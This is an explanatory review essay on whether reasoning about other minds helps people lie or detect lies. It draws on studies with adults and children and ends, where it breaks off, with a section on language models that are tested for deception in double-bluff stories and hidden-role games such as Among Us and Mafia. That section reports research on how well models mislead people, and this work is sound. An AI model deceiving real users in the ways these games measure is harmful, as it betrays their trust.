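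Some people still tell the truth when they expect a lie to earn them more. In Sutter's experiment, about a third of senders gave up €1 by telling a truth they expected the receiver to believe, but only 9% gave up €10. Lafky and colleagues' results suggest that a dislike of lying explains little of the truth-telling in their game, where the truth was often profitable.

Receivers in the same game took messages literally 59% of the time. Much of this behaviour doesn't show how many steps they reasoned, because receivers at steps 1 and 3 both answer "Blue" with X. Their answers to "Either" are more informative. When senders said "Either", the colour was green 92% of the time, so Y would have earned about 74 points. Yet 49% of receivers who heard it chose Z and got 50, missing an inference that takes three steps. Y was the second most common answer.

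### Planting evidence and reading it

A liar must also consider how believable a lie is. Oey, Schachner and Vul, in *Designing and Detecting Lies by Reasoning About Other Agents* (2023), describe both roles with one recursive model. The sender estimates how likely the receiver is to detect each possible lie, and the receiver works out whether the sender would lie and, if so, how. An earlier conference paper, *Designing good deception*, compared such a model with one that had no theory of mind and one with perfect knowledge of the opponent. It argued that people balance what a lie would gain against how plausible it is, assuming their partner is rational.

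Tan, Jara-Ettinger and Berke, in *Reasoning about knowledge in lie production*, add that senders have to consider what the receiver may privately know. They cite earlier findings that people fit their lies to the other person's beliefs, even when their own beliefs differ.

In *Leave a trace* (Teo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the deceiver leaves physical evidence instead of sending a message. One of two flatmates walks to the fridge, takes a snack and drops crumbs somewhere on the way back. Teo and colleagues asked 100 people to draw the route on a floor plan. Half were just fetching a snack. The others were stealing one and wanted to avoid suspicion. In the recursive model, a thief chooses a route p with a low value of

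$$C(p) = w \cdot \text{length}(p) + (1-w)\cdot \text{accusation}(p)$$

where accusation(p) measures how likely a detective who expects direct routes is to blame the thief, and w sets how much the thief cares about a short walk.

Thieves took longer routes back from the fridge, by about two floor tiles on average, but not on the way there, when they had no crumbs to drop. People therefore took the two steps of reasoning needed to mislead a trusting detective, though less thoroughly than the model, whose routes were 4.5 tiles longer.

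Another 100 people acted as detectives. Each saw where the crumbs had fallen and moved a slider towards the flatmate they suspected. Those who knew that the thief wanted to avoid blame were about 10 points less certain, on a scale from 0 to 50 in each direction. The recursive model predicts this too, since a careful thief leaves less revealing crumbs. But a simple formula based on each flatmate's distance from the fridge and the crumbs matched the suspicious detectives' answers better than the model did.

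Teo and colleagues conclude that people are good at planning deception but struggle to reason about it. They call both the misleading thief and the wary detective level 2, although on the common count the detective needs a third step. The results support the claim about planning better than the claim about reasoning. The researchers placed the crumbs themselves, to produce a wide range of predictions, so there was no real thief for the detectives to identify. Uncertainty was often the right response to evidence that a deceiver might have planted. The detectives became more cautious, but the experiment can't show whether they were reasoning about the thief's plan or trusting all evidence less.

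### Do receivers take fewer steps than senders?

Receivers in these experiments often failed to recover the truth, but this doesn't mean they reasoned less deeply than senders. In Cai and Wang's experiment, receivers seem to reason more or less deeply than senders depending on how one explains why 11 people always picked 5. Lafky and colleagues found equilibrium beliefs more often among receivers than among senders, though in at most half of cases. Wang and colleagues tracked eye movements and estimated levels of reasoning only for senders. They suggest tracking receivers' eyes as well, which might distinguish a receiver who works through the sender's plan from one who ignores the message.

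A difference in ability can't easily explain Cai and Wang's results, because the same people played both roles. It could still matter in harder tasks. Teo and colleagues suggest that simulating a deceptive thief may have been too hard for their detectives, even though each had practised as a thief first, and that larger rewards for accuracy might lead detectives to reason more deeply. In earlier experiments, including Oey and colleagues', changing the penalty for an accusation affected both liars and lie detectors.

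Senders and receivers had different incentives to take further steps. In Cai and Wang's session, a sender gained 23 points a round by moving from honesty to a simple lie, and fewer than three more by always saying 9. A receiver gained 14 points by correcting for the simple lie, and nothing by taking two further steps. A receiver who gave the best reply to the actual senders would have earned another five points, but would have needed to know how common each kind of sender was. Receivers therefore had more to gain from knowing the senders better than from reasoning more deeply.

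Trust was highest where receivers knew least about the sender's motives. Sutter's receivers could not know that the sender wanted something different, and 72% followed the message. This was reasonable, because 54% of senders told the truth, though many of them hoped to be disbelieved. Receivers who could see the conflict of interest were more careful. In Cai and Wang's game, the correlation between the message and the receiver's pick fell from 0.97 to 0.54 as the bias rose from 0.5 to 4. Lafky and colleagues also had senders announce a move before a game of matching pennies, and the message had no significant influence on receivers' choices.

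## Does skill at reading minds make people better liars or better lie detectors?

To find out whether people who are good at reading minds are also better at lying or detecting lies, psychologists test people's theory of mind separately and compare the scores with how well the same people lie or detect lies. Experiments with payoffs don't answer this question because they show only how far people reason in a particular game. Most research on lying involves children, whose theory of mind is still developing, while most research on detection involves adults who judge strangers.

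### Telling a lie and keeping it up

Psychologists usually test children's theory of mind with a story about a false belief. In *It takes one to know one*, Yeter, Kooi and colleagues (2025) told children about Kevin, who puts chocolate in a drawer. His sister Marieke moves it to a toy box, not knowing that he can see her through the window. Their mother moves it again while Kevin and Marieke are out of the room. The first-order question is where Kevin will look (the toy box), and the second-order question is where Marieke thinks he will look (the drawer).

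To test lying, researchers often tell a child not to peek at a hidden toy, then leave her alone with it. Most children peek, and many then deny it. The researcher next asks the child to guess what the toy is. Children under five who have lied often name it correctly, which shows that they peeked. Yeter and colleagues call this semantic leakage, which means revealing something an honest speaker could not have known.

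A child who denies peeking at the toy may not be thinking about the researcher at all. She may only mean that she wishes she hadn't peeked. To keep up the lie, she has to work out what the researcher would expect to hear from a child who hadn't seen the toy. So if theory of mind helps liars, it should help more with keeping up a lie than with the first denial.

Lee and Imuta (2021), in *Lying and Theory of Mind*, pooled 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14 and found a correlation of 0.23 between theory of mind and lying. The link was strongest for keeping up a lie and weakest for lies that children told spontaneously. Sai and colleagues (2021), in *Theory of mind, executive function, and lying in children*, pooled 47 papers and found a correlation of 0.17. Executive function, the group of mental skills that includes working memory and self-control, had a weaker correlation with lying,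 at 0.13, but the correlation was higher for keeping up lies than for first lies.

These effects are small. A correlation of 0.23 means theory of mind accounts for about 5% of the variation in lying. If we split children into equal halves on each measure, about 57% of those with better theory of mind would be in the top half for lying, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

Lee and Imuta also found a stronger link with first-order theory of mind than with second-order. This fits the simple lies that many of these studies use. A child who lies about where a toy is needs to think about only one belief, the listener's belief about the toy.

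### Does better theory of mind cause lying?

Correlations can't settle this, so Ding, Wellman and colleagues ran an experiment, reported in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015). Three-year-olds hid a sweet under one of two cups. A researcher then asked where it was and always chose the cup the child pointed to, so the child could win the sweet only by pointing to the empty one.

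The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* reports that 42 children who told the truth in all ten rounds went on to the training. Some learned about beliefs. For example, they discovered that a pencil box contained something else and considered what another person would expect to find in it. The rest did exercises unrelated to minds. After six sessions, the children who had learned about beliefs lied more than the others, and the difference lasted for over a month.

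This is good evidence that learning about beliefs can lead a child to start lying. It is weaker evidence that lying requires such learning, because children in the comparison group also lied more as they repeated the game. Pointing to the empty cup always works, so a child can learn to do it without thinking about what the researcher believes.

Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) found further signs of this in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*. They tested 97 Chinese children three times over eight months, using a similar game with stickers. At the first test, when the children were nearly four, they lied in 4.6 of 10 rounds on average, although only 10% passed the false-belief test. Passing it did not predict later lying, but understanding that other people can want different things did. However, 91% of the children already understood this at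 the start, so the prediction depends on the roughly nine children who did not.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, tried to train deeper reasoning in 66 children aged 9 and 10 who had not told a polite lie about a disappointing present. About half of them spent four lessons discussing stories about misunderstandings, persuasion, jokes and double bluffs, including what one character thought another was thinking. The others discussed stories about physical events. Two weeks later, the first group was more likely to tell a polite lie, but the effect had faded after six months.

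Each group had its own teacher and took its lessons together, so differences between the two classes may have contributed to the result. Polite lies also differ from the deception in the house sale because they are meant to spare the listener's feelings.

Skill at lying may not lead people to lie more often. *Theory of Mind and Concealing vs. Forthcoming Communication in Adolescence* cites a study in which young adolescents with better theory of mind were more likely to tell only occasional lies, usually to benefit others. How often people lie is therefore a poor measure of how well they can lie.

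### Evidence from autism

Many autistic people find theory-of-mind tests difficult. If deception depends on the same ability, they should find it difficult too. *Deceptive behaviour in autism* (Bagnall, Russell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 28 studies with 641 autistic participants. Most found that autistic children deceived less often, or less successfully, than other children.

Autistic children had particular trouble keeping up a lie. In one study, 14 of 15 autistic children lied about having looked at a forbidden object, but only one of the 14 then pretended not to know what it was. In another, eight of 16 lied and five of the eight kept up the pretence. In a third study, however, autistic children answered follow-up questions as plausibly as other children did.

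Some people deceived an opponent without being able to say what the opponent would believe. In one game, players hid an object and could lay a false trail. Six of 14 autistic adolescents and adults deceived their opponent, compared with 15 of 16 non-autistic children. When the researchers asked where the opponent would look, only two of the six successful autistic players answered correctly, while 12 of the 15 successful children did. However, a similar study found no significant difference between autistic participants and non-autistic children.

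It is also unclear whether theory of mind explains autistic people's difficulty with deception. In one study, players had to point to an empty box while seeing the prize in another. Autistic players did no better when the researchers removed the opponent, which suggests that the visible prize was hard to ignore. But in a different study, autistic children could physically keep an opponent from a prize but had trouble deceiving one, which suggests that the difficulty lay in thinking about beliefs.

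The review has little evidence on deeper reasoning, because only two of its 28 studies tested second-order beliefs. One linked them to keeping up a lie in non-autistic children but not in autistic children, and the other found no effect on lying in either group. In a study of adults, autistic participants deceived their opponent as successfully as other adults did, but the opponent was a computer, which has no beliefs to manipulate.

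### How well do people judge strangers?

In the usual lie-detection experiment, people watch or listen to strangers and decide who is lying. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. On average, judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

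Verdicts this weak are of little use when lies are rare. Judges classified 47% of lies and 39% of truths as lies. If one statement in ten is a lie, then when a judge calls a statement a lie, the chance that it is one rises only from 10% to about 12%.

Accuracy is low partly because liars give little away. Researchers have examined 158 possible signs of deception, such as particular gestures or ways of speaking. Most had no connection with lying, and the rest were generally only weakly linked to it.

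Bond and DePaulo's second study, *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), compared people as liars and as judges of lies across 247 samples. It removed the variation that luck would produce and found that judges' ability to detect lies had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. The best judges did no better than the luckiest guessers would have. People differed more in their ability to lie, and the outcome depended most on how honest the speaker seemed, whether lying or not.

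Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2023), in *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?*, point out that earlier studies had not separated speakers from their individual statements, which makes it hard to conclude from those studies that lying is a skill and detecting lies is not. For their own study, they collected several statements from each speaker and over 45,000 judgments. Individual statements accounted for 21% of the variation in accuracy, mostly because people judged truths more accurately than lies. Speakers were not consistently easy or hard to read, and judges accounted for less than 0.01% of the variation.

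For example, judges correctly believe the truths told by a speaker who always seems honest, but they also believe her lies, so their average accuracy is no better or worse with her than with anyone else. She is still an effective liar, but this may be because of her face or manner rather than any reasoning about her audience. The large differences between speakers in Bond and DePaulo's work therefore don't show that deeper reasoning makes a better liar.

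The communication researcher Timothy Levine has proposed that a few transparent liars explain the 54% figure. If 8% of statements were transparent and people guessed about the rest, they would be right 54% of the time. But the results of Volz and colleagues suggest that certain statements, rather than certain people, are transparent.

Other research has also found a lack of differences between judges. Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, found that judges didn't differ more when they couldn't understand the speaker's language. A second experiment with 117 German speakers, who could understand what they heard, gave the same result.

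ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016), in *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?*, disagree with this bleak picture. They argue that people do register lies, but that these reactions are often unconscious. On their account, accuracy improves when missing a lie would be dangerous, or when people worry less about the consequences of accusing someone. If they are right, observers may notice more than their verdicts suggest. But an unconscious reaction doesn't tell an observer what the truth is, so this would be noticing without seeing through.

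Theory of mind may still be useful to a judge, but deeper reasoning can't help the judge tell a liar from an honest person if the two look and sound the same. The sceptical seller in the fruit game likewise learned nothing when every buyer behaved alike.

### Do good liars make good judges?

If lying and detecting lies depend on the same skill, people who are good at one should be good at the other. Wright, Berry and Bird (2012), in *You Can't Kid a Kidder*, tested this with 51 adults, who took turns in small groups giving true or false opinions while the others judged whether the speaker was lying. Better liars tended to be better at detecting lies, with a correlation of about 0.35. Neither skill was related to intelligence or emotional ability. Wright and colleagues reported the link again in a 2015 study.

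With 51 people, a correlation of 0.35 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.57. It is also hard to reconcile with Bond and DePaulo's finding that real ability to detect lies has a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. If each person judges 20 statements, luck alone would give their accuracy scores a standard deviation of about 11 points. Nearly all the differences in scores would then come from luck, and even a perfect link between the two skills would produce an observed correlation of less than 0.1.

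This may be because face-to-face contests bring out differences that video clips don't. But in another experiment, where participants all judged one another, the data did not support a general skill at deception. The most noticeable pattern was one liar who seemed unusually transparent.

Few studies have compared adults' theory of mind with their ability to detect lies. In *Deception Detection and Truth Detection Are Dependent on Different Cognitive and Emotional Traits*, Stewart, Wright and Atherton (2019) showed 115 people clips of liars and truth-tellers in real, high-stakes situations. Participants who were better at working out what others think were also better at spotting the lies, though not the truths. This is the clearest evidence that theory of mind helps adults detect lies. However, the researchers compared several abilities with two kinds of accuracy, which makes a chance finding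 more likely, so the result needs a larger replication.

### What it takes to catch a slip

People are much better at detecting a lie when it contains a mistake. Yeter and colleagues told 128 Dutch-speaking children, aged 4 to 14, about a mother who finds a half-eaten apple in her bed. She asks her two sons who put something there. Peter says he didn't put anything in the bed, while Tom says he didn't put an apple in it. Since she never mentioned an apple, Tom has given himself away.

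Of the children, 87% correctly chose Tom, but some had guessed, and one said it was because Tom looked fat. In all, 73% chose him and gave the right reason, including every child aged 12 or over. In an earlier experiment, Yeter and colleagues found that adults were 90% accurate with lies that contained this kind of slip, but did no better than chance with lies that didn't.

Children who could explain the first-order answer in the story about the chocolate identified and explained the slip 79% of the time, compared with 43% for those who couldn't. The link remained after controlling for age, although the second group had only 21 children. Once the researchers accounted for first-order reasoning, second-order reasoning made no difference. Research on younger children is less consistent, and one study of three-year-olds found no link between theory of mind and the ability to detect lies.

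To catch Tom, his mother only has to consider what an innocent boy would know. This is step 1 reasoning, because she compares his words with what she would expect from someone who isn't trying to deceive her. To avoid the slip, Tom needed to think about what she expects an innocent boy to know, which takes step 2. In this case, the observer needs fewer steps to notice the lie than the liar needs to hide it. The ℵ-IPOMDP detector makes the same kind of comparison as Tom's mother.

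An observer may notice something odd and still not consider that it might be a lie. In *An Examination of the Motives for Attributing and Interpreting Deception*, Tilkeridou, Moraitou and colleagues (2024) asked 76 older people with memory problems that often precede Alzheimer's disease to imagine a partner who privately rolled a die and reported the result. A higher number would earn the partner more and the participant less. The participants seemed to recognise that something was wrong when the partner reported a high number, but they showed less interest in checking the roll than 55 highly educated young adults did. The two groups differed greatly in age and education, so the study can't show how much the memory problems contributed to this difference.

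### Why people usually believe what they hear

Outside the laboratory, people rarely consider whether a statement is a lie. Levine's truth-default theory, which Top and colleagues use to design their logic of lying, holds that people assume others are honest until something makes them suspicious. This works well when most statements are true. If nine statements in ten are honest, a person who believes everything is right 90% of the time, while judges as accurate as Bond and DePaulo's would be right about 60% of the time.

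Other psychologists see this trust as an informed guess rather than a default. They think people know that most statements are true and rely on that knowledge when they can learn little from a speaker's behaviour. People would guess differently if they knew the speaker had a strong reason to lie. On either account, the listener doesn't need to work out the liar's plan.

According to truth-default theory, people discover most lies afterwards, through confessions or new evidence. In *How People Really Detect Lies*, Park, Levine and colleagues (2002) asked 202 students to describe a lie they had uncovered. Most had relied on other people, physical evidence or a confession, and many had discovered the lie days or longer after hearing it. Fewer than 2% had relied only on how the liar behaved at the time.

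Background knowledge can help even before such evidence appears. In *Content in Context Improves Deception Detection Accuracy*, Blair, Levine and Shaw (2010) gave some judges information about the situation in which people made their statements. These judges averaged 75% accuracy, compared with 57% for judges without it. The information let them check whether a statement made sense, so they depended less on the speaker's manner.

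It is less clear that suspicion alone helps. Some researchers argue that distrustful people become worse at recognising truths because they rely more on mistaken ideas about how liars behave. Critics reply that most of the supposed signs of lying are useless rather than misleading, so relying on them shouldn't systematically lead people to the wrong answer.

### Holding back the evidence

Police interviewers can lead a liar to contradict the evidence by holding it back at first. Suppose somebody has stolen a wallet from a briefcase in a shop, and the police have found a suspect's fingerprints on the briefcase. If the interviewer mentions the fingerprints at once, a guilty suspect can say that she moved the briefcase while looking for something else. If he first asks what she did that day, she may deny having been near the briefcase. An innocent suspect who did move the briefcase has less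 reason to hide that.

Psychologists call this method the strategic use of evidence. It works because a guilty suspect decides what to admit based on what she thinks the interviewer already knows. The table sets out this reasoning using the common count.

| Step | Person | Reasoning | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Innocent suspect | "I'll say what happened" | Mentions the briefcase |
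| 1 | Interviewer | "Her words show what she did" | Takes her account at face value |
| 2 | Guilty suspect | "He will believe me if he has no evidence" | Denies touching the briefcase |
| 3 | Interviewer | "She thinks I have no evidence" | Asks about the briefcase before revealing the fingerprints |
| 4 | Guilty suspect | "He wants me to think he has no evidence" | Admits touching it and gives an innocent reason |

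Planning the interview therefore takes three steps, the same number as seeing through a simple lie. But the psychologists who designed the method have already done this reasoning, so an interviewer can follow their instructions. At the end, he only has to check whether the suspect's story matches the evidence.

Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2006), in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, tested the method with 82 police trainees and 82 mock suspects. Half of the trainees learned the method, and each trainee interviewed one suspect. Liars contradicted the evidence more often when their interviewer had learned the method. Interviewers who had learned it judged 85.4% of suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for those who had not.

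The gain of 29 percentage points is large, but with only 41 interviews in each group, its 95% interval runs from about 11 to 48 points. In a later review of several experiments, Hartwig, Granhag and Luke (2014) again found that liars contradicted the evidence more than truth-tellers did, and that holding evidence back increased this difference. Hartwig and Granhag had helped develop the method, so large trials by other researchers would be especially useful.

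The method works only if there is evidence that the suspect doesn't know about and can't easily explain. An innocent person who forgets a detail or hides something embarrassing may also contradict the evidence. A guilty suspect who reaches step 4 can give an account that fits whatever the police might have found, but she has to guess correctly what they know. A lack of information can therefore defeat her even if she reasons more deeply than the interviewer.

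### Is depth more useful to the liar?

The evidence fits the idea that theory of mind matters more for telling lies than for catching them. Children with better theory of mind tend to lie more, and training in theory of mind can lead honest children to start lying. Adults, by contrast, differ so little in how well they detect strangers' lies that there is almost no difference for theory of mind to explain.

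This comparison is weaker than it looks because it compares children's lying with adults' detection. Children's scores on simple theory-of-mind tests also vary more than adults', which makes a correlation easier to find. When Yeter and colleagues gave children a lie with a usable clue, theory of mind was linked to detection as well. The difference may therefore depend less on whether people are lying or detecting lies than on how much information researchers gave the judges.

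Most of these studies also test only first-order beliefs, and few go beyond the second order, so they can show that some theory of mind helps a liar but not whether a liar at step 4 does better than one at step 2. Researchers have rarely tested high-order reasoning in adults and then had the same people both tell lies and judge them. People who hold a higher-order belief also may not use it. In an experiment reported in *Attempting to detect a lie* (Grabova, Nielsen and Weizsäcker, 2023), receivers tended to follow a message when they thought the sender expected them to, although a sender with a reason to deceive them would then have been more likely to lie.

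## Do language models deceive better than they detect deception?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play liar and judge in thousands of games, so researchers can compare the two roles more easily than with people. Games from 2025 suggested that models were improving faster at deceiving than at detecting deception, but a larger set of games from 2026 suggests the opposite. In neither set did researchers measure how many steps each side reasoned about the other's mind. Questions about nested beliefs, such as what one person thinks another believes, test that depth more directly.

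### Double bluffs in 2023

Hagendorff (2023), in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, tested ten models in July 2023 with short stories about a burglar. In the simpler story, the prompt says which of two rooms holds an expensive object and asks the model to point the burglar to one of them to prevent the theft. In the harder story, the burglar knows about the plan to name the wrong room, so the model should name the room that holds the object, because he will go to whichever room the model doesn't name. A second pair of stories used labels on boxes instead of directions to rooms.

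Hagendorff calls the two tasks first-order and second-order deception. On the common count, the first is a plain lie at step 2 and the second a double bluff at step 4. Other questions were only about where a trusting or a forewarned person would look. Each cell in the table gives the score for the room story, then the box story, and guessing would score 50%.

| Task (July 2023) | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
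|---|---|---|
| Predict where a trusting person looks | 99%, 83% | 99%, 98% |
| Predict where a forewarned person looks | 86%, 94% | 95%, 99% |
| Mislead a trusting burglar | 90%, 98% | 98%, 100% |
| Mislead a forewarned burglar | 6%, 3% | 12%, 62% |

ChatGPT scored far below chance on the last task, apparently because it treated the forewarned burglar as a trusting one and told the plain lie. GPT-4 nearly always predicted correctly where a forewarned person would look, but often failed to use that prediction when choosing what to say. It therefore had more trouble planning around the person's suspicion than representing it. When Hagendorff added an instruction to think step by step about everyone's intentions, beliefs and knowledge, GPT-4's scores on the double bluff rose to 70% and 73%, while ChatGPT's hardly changed.

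*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a critique of research on deception by language models, objects that these stories leave no hidden mental state to infer, because the prompt describes what the other person knows and supplies the goal. A real liar has to guess whether the listener is suspicious, and the double-bluffers in Sutter's experiment mostly guessed wrong. Hagendorff's scores measure whether a model can act on a given depth of reasoning, but not whether it can judge how deeply an opponent reasons.

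### How many layers can current models follow?

Tests of deeper nesting usually ask where one character thinks another thinks an object is. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) describes one of them, Hi-ToM, in which characters see some events, miss others and sometimes lie to each other. Its questions run from order 0 (where the object is) to order 4 (where A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks it is), with 15 possible answers. *Mind the Perspective* (June 2026) reports results for GPT-5.4 with a prompting method that first narrows the story to what a character knows. The model's accuracy fell from 100% at order 0 to 92.5% at order 1 and 80% at order 4.

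This decline looks mild, but most of the fourth-order questions don't need four layers of reasoning. Suppose Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch somebody move a cake, and each knows that the others are watching. To say where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is, you only need to know where it went. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, measure this with what they call the effective order of a question:

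$$r = |\{s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_k\}| \le k$$

Here k is the number of people in the chain. The latest event that settles what Amy thinks is s₁, the latest that settles what Amy thinks Ben thinks is s₂, and so on. The effective order r is the number of different events on this list. It is 1 for the cake that everybody watched and 4 if each layer depends on a different event.

Only three of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions had an effective order of 4. In 85% of the 120, the right answer was also the answer to a shorter question or the object's real location. You et al. also examined a test with questions labelled up to level six, on which other researchers had reported that language models matched adults. None of its questions had an effective order above three. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* notes that lies make Hi-ToM's higher-order questions especially hard.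 This may be partly because questions involving lies have a higher effective order, averaging 2.4 at the fourth order compared with 1.8 for the rest.

You and colleagues then wrote a test in which every question has as many effective layers as it names. The table gives the average accuracy, published in October 2026, of GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The first column covers stories in prose and in dialogue, and the second covers only the prose versions.

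| Order of question | Answering directly | Prompted to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.5% | 90.3% |
| 2 | 44.6% | 62.0% |
| 3 | 43.6% | 49.8% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 39.3% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 34.8% |

With the models' built-in extended thinking switched on, the averages rose to 60.5% at the fourth order and 57.9% at the fifth. Nesting still limits current models, though much less when they can think at length. In a small pilot, people answered about 9% of the fourth- and fifth-order questions correctly, but they could not reread the stories.

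When models failed, they often answered a shallower question than the one asked. In two smaller models, this accounted for 75% (Gemma 4 31B) and 50% (Qwen3-32B) of the wrong fourth-order answers. ChatGPT seems to have made the same kind of mistake with the forewarned burglar.

The models did much better when they didn't have to work through the nesting themselves. You et al. had each model list who saw or heard each event and who knew about it, and an ordinary program then worked out the answer. When the models also used extended thinking, accuracy reached 83.2% at the fourth order and 85.8% at the fifth. When the researchers supplied correct lists for a sample of questions, the program got every answer right. A model with a suitable tool can thus reason more deeply than it can alone.

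These results weakly suggest that models may find lying easier than detecting lies. A liar has to answer a first-order question about the observer's beliefs, while a sceptic has to answer a second-order question about the liar's. Accuracy was lower on second-order questions than on first-order ones, by about 28 points with step-by-step reasoning and 29 without it. But the questions were about who saw an object move, and nobody was trying to fool the model. An observer can also notice many lies without answering a second-order question, as the mother did when Tom mentioned the apple.

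### Hidden-role games in 2025

In a hidden-role game, a few players secretly work against the rest, who try to identify them and vote them out. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) uses a text version of the video game of the same name. Five crewmates do tasks on a spaceship while two impostors kill crewmates and pretend to work. When a player reports a body or calls a meeting, everyone talks for three rounds and then votes on whom to eject. Crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting both impostors. Impostors win by killing enough crewmates or surviving until the 50-step limit.

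Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games with 18 models that were popular in April 2025. They gave each model one Elo rating as an impostor, for deception, and another as a crewmate, for detection. Elo is the system that chess players use. After each game, an impostor's rating R changes to R′:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_c - R)/400}}, \qquad R' = R + 32\,(S - E)$$

R_c is the crewmates' average rating, E is the impostor's expected chance of winning, and S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher deception ratings than the others, while smaller and non-reasoning models were about as good at detection as the most advanced ones. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso concluded that progress was improving deception more than detection.

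The make-up of the teams could produce some of this gap. Each game has two impostors and five crewmates. If a team is as strong as its average member, replacing one impostor with a better model helps its team two and a half times as much as replacing one crewmate. Detection ratings would then vary less than deception ratings, even if models differed equally in both skills. A separate set of 400 games between two models is less open to this objection. Llama 3.3, the larger model, did better as an impostor, and Phi-4 did better as a crewmate, but two models are too few to show a trend.

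In *The Traitors*, Curvo (2025) reported a similar gap. The paper uses a game in which three traitors know everyone's role and seven faithful players do not. Each night the traitors remove one faithful player, and each day everyone talks and votes somebody out. Curvo ran ten games with each of three models, using the same model for all ten players.

| Model (2025) | Faithful players' votes that named a traitor | Traitors who survived |
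|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 93% |

Curvo suggests that deception may improve faster than detection as models advance. However, GPT-4o's traitors faced only GPT-4o's voters, so the two scores largely measure the same thing. Traitors survive when voters choose badly, whether or not the traitors lie well. The 10% is also much worse than guessing. A faithful player who voted at random would name a traitor at least 37% of the time while all three traitors were still in the game. Something was leading GPT-4o's voters towards innocent players, and shallow reasoning alone would not do that.

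GPT-4o may have been unusually easy to deceive. *Among Them* (2025) reports 640 games of another text version of *Among Us*, in which GPT-4o also won very few games as a crewmate. Gemini Pro 1.5 won 80% of its games as a crewmate, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did well as both crewmate and impostor, so not all models of the time shared this weakness.

### Separating the liar from the judge

Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, reduced the game Mafia to one decision. At night, the mafioso kills one of two villagers, and a detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors then talk for two rounds and vote to arrest someone. The remaining villager usually has to choose between two players who accuse each other. Costa and Vicente played 14,000 games with ten models and fitted the mafioso's chance of winning, p, with

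$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = v\,(m-d)$$

where m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at telling the truth persuasively, and v is how well the villager responds to the difference between them. If v is zero, the villager is guessing and the mafioso wins half the time.

Larger models had no consistent advantage. Grok 3 Mini, a small model, was the best villager and voted correctly in 85.7% of games. Claude Sonnet 4 was the worst at 50.6%, about the same as guessing and behind much smaller models such as Mistral 7B. Nearly all deceivers used the same plan, accusing the detective in return, and their success depended on how well they carried it out.

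This design varies one role at a time more cleanly than the other games do. But it can't show whether a model deceives better than it detects, because m and v are not on the same scale. Adding the same number to every m and d leaves all the predictions unchanged, so only differences between deceivers and detectives are meaningful. The design can rank the models as deceivers and, separately, as detectives.

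Some factors that affected the votes had nothing to do with reasoning about minds. Detectives did 7.1 percentage points better when they spoke last, and players named Bob did 2.2 points better than players named Diana.

### The larger study from 2026

Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, returned to *Among Us* with 21 models and 8,718 games. Before and after each discussion, every player stated how likely each other player was to be an impostor. Mirakhor could therefore score deception and detection from beliefs as well as from who won:

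$$\text{detection} = 1 - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\left(b_i(j) - y_j\right)^2, \qquad \text{deception} = \text{average of } \left(b^{\text{before}} - b^{\text{after}}\right)$$

In the first formula, n is the number of players, b_i(j) is the probability player i assigns to player j being an impostor, and y_j is 1 if j is an impostor and 0 otherwise. The second formula gives the average drop in crewmates' suspicion of an impostor during a meeting.

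When each model played against copies of itself, all 21 had negative deception scores. On average, crewmates became more suspicious of an impostor during a meeting, by 0.5 to 16.7 percentage points depending on the model. Detection improved with size, from 0.80 for open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters to 0.83 for those with 26 to 70 billion. Deception did not improve, and the larger models' impostors attracted more suspicion. When Mirakhor paired different models, again only detection improved with size.

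Mirakhor concludes that detection is "solved but deception is not", but both claims are too strong. A crewmate who suspected everyone else equally would already score high on detection. The table compares that score, calculated for the start of the game, with the models' average.

| Crewmates and impostors | Suspecting everyone equally | Models' average | Games won by crewmates |
|---|---|---|---|
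| 4 and 1 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 94% |
| 5 and 1 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 92% |
| 4 and 2 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 46% |
| 5 and 2 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 65% |

The comparison is rough because the first score changes as players die. Still, with two impostors, the models seem to have done no better than if they had suspected everyone equally.

A negative deception score doesn't prove that the deception failed, either. Crewmates share evidence in a meeting, so suspicion of a guilty player tends to rise whatever that player says. By Sobel's definition, deception depends on how suspicious the crewmates would have been after some other message, such as a confession. An impostor who held the rise to five points, when silence would have led to a 20-point rise, would have deceived them quite well.

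The study does show that winning is a poor measure of deception. Across 20 models in mixed games, crewmates' ratings correlated strongly with detection (0.81), but impostors' ratings correlated only weakly with deception (0.22) and better with a score that combines kills and survival (0.47). Impostors often won by killing efficiently and staying alive rather than by talking crewmates out of their suspicions. This weakens the 2025 finding about *Among Us*, because its deception rating depended only on who won.

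### What the rules and the prompts contribute

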